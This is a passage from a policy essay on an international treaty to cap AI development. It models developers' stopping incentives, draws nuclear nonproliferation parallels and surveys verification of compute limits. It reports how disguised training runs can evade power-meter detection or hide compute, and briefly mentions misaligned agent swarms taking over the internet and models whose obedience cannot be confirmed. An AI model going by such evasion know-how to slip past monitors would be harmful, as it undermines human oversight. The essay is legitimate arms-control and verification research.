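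The value of AI below the dangerous level makes restraint harder because the next step is always tempting, but it also means that anyone who stops still keeps a great deal. That value would not necessarily go to the companies, though. If every developer had to stop at the same level, their products would become more alike and competition would push prices down. Customers would gain much of what the companies lost, but the companies are much better placed to lobby against a treaty than customers are to lobby for one.

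### Changing the assumptions

The point at which the developer stops depends heavily on the numbers chosen:

| Assumption | Level at which the developer stops | Chance of crossing before then |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 50% |
| Each step earns 20 | 13 | 80% |
| Each step earns 5 | 5 | 0% |
| Developer bears 20 of the loss | 13 | 80% |
| Developer bears 100 of the loss | 5 | 0% |
| Every step carries a 10% risk, however many came before | Never | 65% after ten steps |

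The last row shows that the developer in the original example stops only because it knows the dangerous level is no higher than 15. Without that knowledge, surviving a step gives it no reason to be more careful about the next one.

If the developer bore 10 percent of the loss instead of 5, it would stop at once. This suggests making companies liable for the harm their models do. But shareholders cannot lose more than their company is worth. Even at its peak of just over $2 trillion, Anthropic was worth about 2 percent of what the world economy produces in a year, so if a catastrophe destroyed a year's output, the courts could bankrupt the company and leave almost all of the damage unpaid. Insurance would not cover the rest. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company warned in its filing that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. The example leaves out that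 executives may also fear for their own lives, but that loss is still tiny compared with what everyone else stands to lose.

The figure of 10 for the world's gain per step is probably too low. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2 percent of the value their innovations created, with most of the rest going to consumers. If AI companies kept the same share, a step that earned the developer 10 would be worth 500 to the world. The best stopping point for the world would then be level 13, and the developer, which stops at 10, would be too cautious.

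This is a serious argument for continuing, but whether it holds depends on how bad the disaster would be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, says he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be terrible, but the damage would equal only a few years of Anthropic's current sales, and a world that expected to cure most diseases might accept some risk of it. Human extinction would be a far greater loss. If the loss from disaster were 100,000 instead of 1,000, the expected loss from the first step would be 10,000, far more than the gain of 500.

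Stopping can also be temporary. Suppose a step's benefit of 10 arrives at 1 a year for ten years, so that waiting a year forgoes 1. For the world, a year's delay at level 5 is worthwhile if safety work in that year reduces the risk of the next step by more than a tenth of a percentage point, from 10 percent to below 9.9. The developer, with only 50 at stake, needs a reduction of more than two percentage points. Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, which would make the delay well worthwhile for both. He wants pacing to give companies and outside evaluators time to check safeguards while training continues.

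The example also assumes a sharp line. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, compares AI to the uncertain, cascading effects of a nuclear winter instead of the sudden effects of a nuclear attack, and warns that all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous dynamics of the arms race. If the harm from each step were 2, then 4, 8 and 16, a world that gained 10 from each could take three steps, see the damage growing and stop, without having to guess where a line lay. But someone would still have to trace the damage to AI and persuade the people making money from it to stop. The harms that CISAC describes as already under way, including disinformation and political polarisation, have not led any major developer to do so.

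### Keeping useful AI and forgoing superintelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, wants to keep AI's existing benefits. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he says the main danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, broad generality and high autonomy. He wants governments to block these systems by limiting computing power and imposing strict liability on developers. Companies could still build what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of the three traits. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can, but it does only that task and does not act on its own. Aguirre expects such tools to provide most of what people want from AI, including new medicines.

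Horowitz and Kahn point out that states have less reason to amass restricted chips if openly available models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most business and military purposes. They offer this as a reason controls would fail, but it also implies that stopping would cost less than the companies fear. Armies and businesses take years to absorb a general-purpose technology, so much of the value of existing models is still unrealized.

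But customers increasingly pay for autonomy. The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's recovery in 2026 partly to a greater focus on agents that automate work, and Franzen reports that Anthropic wants to supply millions of autonomous collaborators for assignments lasting weeks. Aguirre's line therefore falls within the part of the market these companies most want to develop. A programmer can also turn a general model into an agent by connecting it to other software and telling it to keep working, so a company could sell a compliant tool and leave its customers to add the autonomy.

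Rivalry is a more familiar objection. Suppose a developer at level 5 knows that a competitor will go to level 6 whatever the developer does, and that the dangerous level is the same for both. The risk of disaster is 10 percent whether or not the developer follows, so by stopping it gives up a benefit of 10 and is no safer. The same reasoning applies at level 10, where either developer would have stopped if alone. If each expects the other to continue, both will go on.

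Governments are in a somewhat different position because they answer for more of the damage. Suppose each of two governments would bear 300 of the 1,000, and each country earns 10 from a step. At level 5 the expected loss is 30 if either country goes ahead, or both do. The results for one government are:

| | Other government stops | Other government goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | −30 |
| Go on | −20 | −20 |

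Each government does better to stop if the other stops, and to go on if the other goes on. Neither gains by cheating on an agreement it expects the other to keep, so each mainly needs reassurance that the other will keep it. This is a much easier problem than the one two companies face, since at level 5 each company would go ahead even if the other stopped.

The result changes if being alone at the next level brings a military advantage worth, say, 25. Going on while the other stops is then worth 5 instead of −20, and both governments have a reason to cheat. The result therefore depends largely on whether anyone could use superintelligence against a rival. Horowitz and Kahn concede that the first mover could gain a lasting advantage. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that people who build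 superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. If they are right, the winner of the race gets no advantage, and the first table describes the choice. A government need not be certain of this, but it would have to take the possibility seriously and believe that its rival did too.

Amodei worries that declining to build the technology would leave it to authoritarian powers. This is a strong objection to stopping alone, but a weaker one to a joint stop that each side can verify, which Amodei also wants governments to attempt as far as possible.

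The other main objection is that nobody knows where the threshold is. A developer that thinks it has stopped at level 5 may be at 9, or it may be nowhere near danger. If the dangerous level could be anywhere from 5 to 105, the next step would carry a 1 percent risk, and a gain of only 10 would be enough for the world to break even. With the larger gain suggested by Nordhaus's estimate, stopping would be a serious mistake. Aguirre's case is therefore stronger for people who think the danger is fairly close than for those who regard superintelligence as a distant or confused idea. Staying at a chosen level would also take continual effort, because better training methods would keep improving the models that developers could build under a fixed compute limit.

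### Most of the way to a bomb

Nuclear technology is also useful below the threshold. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, reactor fuel around 4 percent, and weapons-grade uranium 90 percent. Most of the effort of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes before it reaches 4 percent.

Engineers measure this effort in separative work units. They first assign a value to each kilogram of uranium, where x is the fraction of uranium-235:

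V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

This gives 5.77 for waste at 0.3 percent, 4.87 for natural uranium, 2.92 for reactor fuel at 4 percent and 1.76 for uranium at 90 percent. The work is the total value of everything that comes out of the plant minus the total value of what went in. Making 1 kilogram of 4 percent fuel takes 9 kilograms of natural uranium and leaves 8 kilograms of waste:

2.92 + (8 × 5.77) − (9 × 4.87) = about 5.3 units

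Making 1 kilogram at 90 percent takes 27.15 kilograms of that fuel. It leaves 26.15 kilograms of material about as rich as natural uranium, which the plant can feed in again at the start:

natural to 4%: 27.15 × 5.3 = about 144 units

4% to 90%: 1.76 + (26.15 × 4.87) − (27.15 × 2.92) = about 50 units

share done by 4%: 144 ÷ (144 + 50) = 74%

Counting atoms makes the reason easier to see. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 4 percent, the plant must remove about 825 of the other atoms, leaving 7 in 175. To reach 90 percent, it has to remove only about 167 more. By the same method, uranium at 60 percent, which Iran began producing in 2021, has already been through about 98 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent.

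A country with a peaceful fuel industry can thus be physically close to a bomb, and nuclear negotiators have always had to deal with valuable activity just below the line. But the commercial value of uranium stops rising long before 90 percent. An ordinary power station has no use for 60 percent fuel, and even most of the new reactor designs that need richer fuel stay below 20. When a country goes higher, other governments can reasonably ask why. (Submarines complicate this, because American ones run on weapons-grade uranium and the NPT does not forbid other members from using such fuel.)

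AI has no such gap in demand. Customers will pay for a model slightly better than the best one available, and probably for the one after that, so a company approaching the dangerous threshold looks like any other company improving its product. The contrast between binary and continuous value therefore needs amending, because both technologies are worth having below the threshold. The difference is that the commercial reward keeps rising up to the threshold only for AI.

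### The bargain on peaceful uses

Because of the gap in demand, the NPT could offer civilian nuclear technology in exchange for giving up the bomb. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided that members keep their promises not to spread or acquire weapons. It also commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. The export cartel that Horowitz and Kahn describe therefore supplies some states with a good deal of civilian technology.

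The treaty does not specify whether this right includes enrichment. Iran insists that it does, and the United States has often disputed that. In a 2009 agreement with Washington, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel in return for nuclear cooperation. It now runs four reactors built by a South Korean company. The Emirates gave up little by making this promise because they could buy fuel abroad.

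Peaceful nuclear assistance can also be misused. India, which never joined the NPT, carried out its first nuclear explosion in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Indian government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion, which was a recognised category at the time.

American engineers carried out 27 nuclear tests for peaceful purposes between 1961 and 1973, hoping to dig canals and harbours and release natural gas. The Soviet Union conducted more than 100, some of them to put out burning gas wells or create reservoirs. Article V of the NPT promised members without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful explosions at low cost. But a nuclear device for digging a canal is also a bomb, and weapon designers can learn from setting it off.

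After Nixon and Brezhnev limited weapon tests to 150 kilotons, either superpower could have avoided the limit by describing a larger test as engineering. The United States and the Soviet Union closed this loophole with the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976, which applied the same limit to any single explosion outside their test sites. The treaty allowed groups of explosions totalling up to 1,500 kilotons, but only if observers from the other side could confirm that no single explosion exceeded 150. The test ban of 1996 forbids peaceful explosions as well as weapon tests, although its members could reopen the question of peaceful explosions if all of them agreed.

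An AI treaty would face similar requests. A drug company might ask to train a general model above the limit, purely to search for medicines. Even if the company had excellent intentions, the model could do much else, and someone could steal or repurpose it. The 1976 treaty is a good precedent for refusing exemptions based on purpose. It also offers a possible compromise, since it allowed each superpower to carry out larger projects when the other could watch. An AI treaty might likewise allow an international laboratory, but no company, to train a model above the limit if the parties agreed to build it and could all observe the work.

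Peaceful nuclear explosions were fairly easy to give up because they had little value. American engineers used them to release natural gas, but the gas was radioactive and the public did not want it. A more capable AI might produce very valuable medicines and scientific discoveries, so a treaty that withheld them would have to provide substantial benefits in return.

The obvious offer to countries far from the frontier is dependable access to models below the threshold, with computing time and help using them. The cost would be small for the industry but large by the standards of nuclear aid. Five percent of Anthropic's sales at the October rate would be about $4 billion a year, whereas the IAEA's technical cooperation fund has about €100 million. Members could also be guaranteed a share of any medicines or other discoveries from a supervised project above the threshold.

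Those countries would reasonably worry that a supplier might cut them off during a political quarrel. Nuclear diplomats have faced the same fear, and since 2019 the IAEA has kept 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members that cannot buy fuel elsewhere, roughly enough for one full load of a typical large reactor. An AI equivalent could be a reserve of computing capacity under international control, running approved models. Giving members the weights would be simpler, but the weights would be harder to take back. Unlike reactor fuel, which is no help in designing a better centrifuge, a good model can also help its owner train the next one.

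The offer could be fairer than the NPT in one respect. The NPT lets only five countries keep nuclear weapons, but if every country stopped at the same level of AI, no group would have a legal right to remain above it. The offer would appeal to countries with no frontier developers, which would gain useful technology now and give up only a distant possibility of building more advanced systems. The United States and China would have much less reason to sign, because both can already build the models they would be offered.

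## Checking compliance

A government that has agreed to stop at a threshold will want to know that its rival has stopped too. Baker and colleagues divide this problem into two tasks, checking that declared chips did the work their owners say they did and looking for undeclared chips and work. The IAEA became good at checking what states had declared about their nuclear programs long before it could find what they hadn't.

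Nuclear verification has a strong record overall. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* compares the systems for preventing the spread of weapons, limiting arsenals and banning tests. It finds no known major failure in the strongest system of each kind. The few serious violations that states are known to have attempted all came to light, though this record would not include undetected cheating. Each of the strong systems replaced a weaker one. For example, Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range missiles.

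### Declarations and registers

Nuclear verification usually starts with a declaration. States without nuclear weapons tell the IAEA how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Inspectors can then check the declaration against what they find.

The AI counterpart is a register listing each chip's serial number, owner and location, with a notice whenever chips move. Parts of this already exist. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 methods by readiness and finds that cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips each customer uses and for how long. These records cover one company at a time and leave out chips that developers own. China already requires developers to register and test models, under rules the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations. But those filings go to Chinese officials,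 and a treaty partner would need to see at least some of them.

Compute thresholds also depend on developers' declarations for now. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check how much computation a developer used for training.

### What outsiders can see

Some treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, including the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, had no inspectors. Each country relied on satellites and other "national technical means", and promised not to interfere with the other's. This worked because missile silos are large and take months to build.

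Big data centres are also conspicuous. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. A site like that needs its own substation and gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect. But 5,000 chips draw only 7 megawatts, so a site that size could easily be mistaken for a factory.

Low thresholds are even harder to police from a distance. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, took roughly 4 × 10²³ FLOP to train, two-fifths of the level at which the MIRI draft's ban begins. According to Ansari, its training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, about as much as a large supermarket uses. Satellites can therefore help enforce a limit on giant projects, but enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require people or instruments on the ground.

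### On-site inspection

New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year at short notice, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and counted the re-entry vehicles on it. The chance that random checks will expose a false declaration is:

chance = 1 − (1 − share of false entries)^(number of checks)

If one missile in ten carried more warheads than its owner had declared, ten checks would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one in a hundred did, the chance would fall to about 10 percent. Even a 10 percent chance has some deterrent value, because a single discovery exposes the breach. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

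Chips are easier to sample. A data centre with 100,000 chips, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. If 1 percent of the servers did not match the register, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mismatch. They would need to check about the same number at a site ten times larger.

Scher and Thiergart think governments could start such inspections immediately, with cameras to make sure that no chips leave. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further and suggests stationing inspectors alongside employees, whom they could question about their work. It compares hiding an unapproved training run from them to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison is fair for a large declared site but less so for a site the inspectors don't know about. Baker roughly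 calculates that the direct cost of inspecting data centres would be no more than states already accept for nuclear non-proliferation. The risk that inspectors might learn a company's secrets is probably a bigger obstacle than the money.

### Watching the gate

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned a class of missiles, so each side wanted to verify that the other had stopped making them. American inspectors lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, and Soviet inspectors lived near a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. According to a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, they could patrol the perimeter, watch every exit continuously, install monitoring equipment and inspect certain railcars as they left. At Magna, the equipment included traffic lights, gate switches and closed-circuit television.

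The Americans had the harder job. Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 missile but also made missiles that the treaty allowed, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. Magna had stopped making motors for the banned American missile before the treaty took effect. The arrangement was still reciprocal, and the two inspection agencies treated reciprocity as a principle. Some practical questions at Votkinsk took more than a year to settle, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. Monitoring continued until 31 May 2001, when the treaty's inspection rights ended.

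Magna is a useful precedent for AI because the plant belonged to a private company, Hercules. The American general in charge promised that escorts would accompany the Soviet inspectors at all times, "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more". AI companies could expect a similar arrangement.

A finished model leaves a data centre by cable, so an AI gate monitor would have to watch the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would record a cryptographic fingerprint of everything entering or leaving the site. The operator would keep the data and give the verifier only the fingerprints. Later, the verifier could pick fingerprints at random and require the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where others could check it without showing the verifier the contents.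 Passive splitters in the optical fibre would let the operator see exactly what the verifier received, so neither side would have to trust a processor built by the other.

The sampling formula works well here because computers can make far more checks than visiting inspectors can. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. A connection of 100 gigabits a second, running at full capacity, carries 1,000 terabytes in about 22 hours. A one-terabyte model smuggled out in that traffic would make up 0.1 percent of the data, so 3,200 checks would very probably find it if the records were of similar size.

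The device exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of a forbidden computation out of the building, but it would not stop the computation itself. It would be useless if the site had another, unmonitored connection, so someone would still have to inspect the building.

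### The Joint Verification Experiment

The test-ban treaties use remote sensors to detect explosions. Baker describes a network of about 300 stations that pick up sound and shock waves or sample the air for particles. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, shared the Reagan administration's doubts about seismic estimates and described CORRTEX, the alternative the administration preferred.

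Engineers using CORRTEX lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and electrical pulses sent down the cable come back sooner as it gets shorter. The engineers can use the return times to calculate how fast the shock wave is spreading through the rock. The physicist Frederick Lamb explains that the shock wave's initial speed increases with the bomb's yield. He also notes that the method is more intrusive than seismology, since foreign technicians have to work beside a nuclear test.

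In December 1987 the two foreign ministers agreed to try out the methods together, and their governments signed a detailed agreement the following May. The United States set off the first explosion, code-named Kearsarge, in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and a Soviet team measured it. On 14 September an American team measured a Soviet explosion at the test site in Kazakhstan.

Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, recorded the second explosion at four stations up to 750 kilometres away and estimated its yield at 118 kilotons. They used a formula from Nevada, but one for a type of wave that travels through the Earth's crust and is less affected by the hot rock below it. Their estimate was well below the limit, which suggested that seismology could be used to check compliance when analysts chose the right type of wave.

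The experiment showed that each government could let the other's technicians measure a nuclear test on its territory, and it prepared the way for the verification protocol of 1990. It also brought the two countries' weapons scientists together. *Lab-to-Lab*, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' archive of their later collaboration, begins its account with the experiment.

It did not settle whether CORRTEX had been necessary. Gregory van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban had exaggerated the uncertainty in seismic estimates and then called it a fatal flaw. In their account, the negotiations improved verification and changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance. But the negotiations also show how a government that dislikes a treaty can keep asking for better instruments. Anyone negotiating over AI should agree in advance how much error to accept.

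### Reading a chip's work from its power use

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether electricity use can reveal AI training, much as seismic waves reveal an explosion. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the sensors already built into chips. They collected more than 100 hours of readings from 152 workloads, including 59 training jobs disguised as something else. Their software identified training with about 98 percent accuracy overall, but it caught the hardest disguise only 43 percent of the time. The operator controls the software that reports these readings, so a verifier could not rely on them alone.

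Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* by clamping an external probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for previously unseen models. They then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. The software detected three of them at least 99 percent of the time. It detected the fourth 48 to 88 percent of the time, or at least 98 percent with an added rule.

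In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the supply current of a chip doing its declared work and had software flag anything different, rather than teaching the software to recognise training. It caught all 188 hidden episodes of training in a day's recordings, usually within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a site with 16,000 chips would produce about 44,000 false alarms a day. A verifier would probably have to ignore alarms from single chips and look for many chips raising the alarm together, as they should if they are all training one model.

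Kimpson's method works only if the original recording is sound. With a faulty one, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign that it was failing. Inspectors can catch some of these failures by running a known training job and checking that the alarm goes off. In such a test, the working monitor flagged every window, while one of the faulty versions flagged 0.17 percent.

A meter on every chip would be expensive, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, considered a single meter for a whole facility. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, then use less power while they exchange results, and repeat the cycle about once a second. In simulations, the researchers' software detected this rhythm in at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute observations of other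 work. Runs using the strongest disguise they tried escaped detection over a whole day in 13 percent of cases. In small-scale tests, this disguise also increased the computation needed to get the same result by 93 to 267 percent, a heavy burden under a treaty that limits chips. But nobody has tried the method at a real data centre, and any other work with a similar rhythm would cause a false alarm.

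Detecting that training is under way is easier than measuring how much computation took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, examines the measurement problem using data from Nvidia A100 chips. The energy needed for each operation varies with the numbers and formats involved, so the same energy use can reflect very different amounts of computation. The researchers found that an operator could hide computation equal to at least 41 percent of a chip's declared capacity from a power meter. When the verifier could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, and had several other advantages, the upper limit on hidden computation fell to 5.9 percent.

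If these shares held for the 16,000 newer chips in the earlier example, with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would mean:

capacity over 65 days: 16,000 × 10¹⁵ × (5.6 × 10⁶ seconds) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations

41 percent: 3.7 × 10²⁵

5.9 percent: 5.3 × 10²⁴

Even the best case leaves room for five runs at MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. That case would be good enough for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, at least over those 65 days.

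### Accounting for chip-hours

Scher and Thiergart describe a more demanding form of bookkeeping, in which the operator records what every chip did and the verifier confirms as much of the record as possible. The two then check whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 690,000 chip-hours. A site with 16,000 chips has 140 million chip-hours a year, so the verifier would have to account for more than 99.5 percent of them. For a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, accounting for about half would be enough, so a treaty with a lower threshold needs much better records.

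The verifier can check a record by re-running part of the work. For training, the developer would save copies of the model at intervals, and the verifier would repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of training to see whether one copy led to the next.

Comparing results is difficult because two computers can give slightly different answers to the same calculation even when no one is cheating, since they round numbers as they go. For example, if a machine that keeps only three significant digits adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice and gets 1,000. If it adds the fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. Chips add thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and software. *Hawkeye (2026)* notes that such differences can build up during training until the final weights differ, so a mismatch is not proof of cheating.

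In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that most of this apparent randomness is predictable for inference. When the hardware type, software version and a few other settings stayed the same, repeated runs matched to the last bit. The exceptions came from a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces the rounding of several types of Nvidia chip, so the verifier does not need to own the same hardware. The operator would have to record one extra number at each step, the count of requests the chip was handling together.

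This is probably the most encouraging result of the year for verification, because it replaces a judgement about whether two answers are close enough with a pass or fail. It covers only inference, though, and the full test of the program used a small model with 4 billion parameters. Re-running a company's work also requires a data centre that both governments trust with the company's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

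### Chips that report on themselves

Chips could also produce evidence of compliance themselves. Some can already run software in a sealed area and issue a signed statement identifying the program. *Beyond Training (2026)* estimates that companies could offer this for inference within two or three years of a legal requirement. The necessary hardware exists, but the major AI services the paper examined did not offer it to their customers.

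A chip could also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a message and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. The test depends on the chip's signing key staying secret, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a determined government.

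A meter built into chips to count their operations would be the closest match to a compute limit. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop one and another four years before enough chips had it. During those five and a half to eight years, developers could find much more efficient ways to train models. Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty most needs are the least mature. The meter could be breakable, though, as long as inspectors could see that someone had broken it, which is how they use IAEA seals.

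### Whistleblowers and interviews

People can reveal what instruments miss, such as an undeclared data centre. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: features inside chips, devices that tap the network, and external sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These three need little new technology, so they are the closest to ready, but no one knows how well they would work.

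The more people know about a secret project, the more likely it is that at least one will report it. If each has a 5 percent chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is 92 percent with 50 people and 40 percent with ten. AI is doing a growing share of the work at leading developers, so a secret project may need fewer people than it once did.

Whistleblowers also need protection. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. A treaty could offer staff asylum abroad and require each government to let them speak confidentially to inspectors, though a government set on cheating might not honour that requirement.

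The technical and human methods compare roughly as follows:

| Method | What it can show | State at the end of 2026 | Further work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Where declared chips are | Usable | Access |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites, false records | Usable, effect uncertain | Legal protection |
| Power meters | Whether chips are training | Single-chip trials and simulations | Trials in real data centres |
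| Re-running work | Whether records are true | Exact matches for inference | Tests on training, a trusted facility |
| Network gateway | What leaves the site | Design | A few months for a demonstration |
| Secure processor added to existing chips | What the chips are doing | In development | Under two years to design and test, by Scher and Thiergart's estimate |
| Meter built into new chips | Number of operations | Research | 5½ to 8 years |

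### What no instrument can measure yet

These methods all check where chips are, what kind of work they do and how much. They don't show what a finished model can do or how it would behave if it were not monitored.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, consider the main gap between nuclear and AI verification to be the lack of an agreed measurement that can detect harmful AI behaviour before it happens. Their nuclear example is the INF Treaty, which banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their different warheads, and experts on both sides could check the result against an agreed standard. AI researchers are trying to read a model's workings directly from its weights, but their methods do not yet give evidence that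 all experts would accept.

Neither nuclear nor AI inspectors can measure intentions. Nuclear inspectors can do their work without knowing whether a government plans to use its missiles, because physicists know how much plutonium it takes to make a bomb. AI inspectors have no comparable figure for computation.

Testing finished models is only a partial check on compliance. Scher and Thiergart distinguish two problems: confirming that inspectors are testing the right model, and ensuring that the test itself is sound. Sealed hardware may soon solve the first by verifying that the tested weights are the ones in use. The second depends on a science of testing that they describe as still in its early stages. They also suggest that countries could train their models to refuse to help break the agreement. They think this is probably feasible for present systems after a few years' work but could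 be extremely difficult for much more capable ones, whose obedience would be hard to confirm.

### How a breach would show

The United States detected the best-known breach of the INF Treaty after the treaty's inspections had ended. In the 2010s it accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), American officials gave Russia the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies involved and Russia's own designation for the launcher. Russia denied the violation, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The case shows that intelligence can detect a breach, but that a government sure of its evidence may still be unable to make the other side admit anything.

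An AI breach would probably first appear as a discrepancy. Chips in the sales records might be missing from the register, a site might use more power than its declared work would require, or a re-run might give the wrong answer. Most discrepancies would be innocent. Suppose 1,000 data centres have meters that catch a disguised run 87 percent of the time and give a false alarm at 0.1 percent of honest sites each day. If one site is cheating, the verifier should expect about one false alarm and 0.87 true alarms a day, so each alarm is slightly more likely to be false than true.

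The verifier would then need a second, independent source. It could ask for the site's records, re-run some of the work and finally send inspectors. An honest operator should be able to clear up most alarms at one of these stages. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheating state may refuse to cooperate, but a treaty can make the refusal itself a violation. The verifier would then not have to prove what happened inside a building it could not enter.

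### Where a verifier could start now

Panda and McKeon advise preparing the technical work even when a political opening seems unlikely. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, also calls for research on methods that both countries can trust. A verifier with a modest budget could reasonably proceed in this order:

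1. Start registering new chips at the factory.
2. Have developers keep the records that re-running requires, including software versions and intermediate copies of models. No one can recreate these later.
3. Fund the slow hardware now, starting with the secure processor for existing chips and the meter for new ones.
4. Set up confidential channels for whistleblowers, and train inspectors to count chips and interview staff at a few volunteer sites.
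5. Test power meters and the network gateway at a working data centre, with one team trying to hide a training run and another trying to find it.
6. Hold an AI version of the Joint Verification Experiment. Each country would carry out a harmless training run of known size while the other's engineers measured it, and the two would then compare their figures.

The last step could come sooner if it were politically feasible. A small run on a few hundred chips would cost little and need not involve any company's secrets. Both governments would also learn how large their measurement errors are before they choose a threshold that depends on them.

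## Terms both sides can accept: secrecy and unequal positions

In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered to let foreign inspectors visit the Soviet Union three times a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests. The United States asked for seven visits. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed with Britain that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes. The superpowers went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

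### Three inspections or seven

Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. The United States originally wanted 20 visits a year. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, trace this figure to a plan to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 a year. Suppose that ten of the 100 were secret tests and that inspectors chose sites at random. Their chance of visiting at least one test site would be:

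20 inspections: 90 percent

7 inspections: 53 percent

3 inspections: 27 percent

Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but seismology could not establish that seven visits were safe and three were not. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both numbers as political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* reports that Kennedy administration officials themselves disagreed about how many inspections they needed. Officials had treated eight to ten as enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy would consider six or even five. In April 1963 the press reported a Western offer of 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year (Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*).

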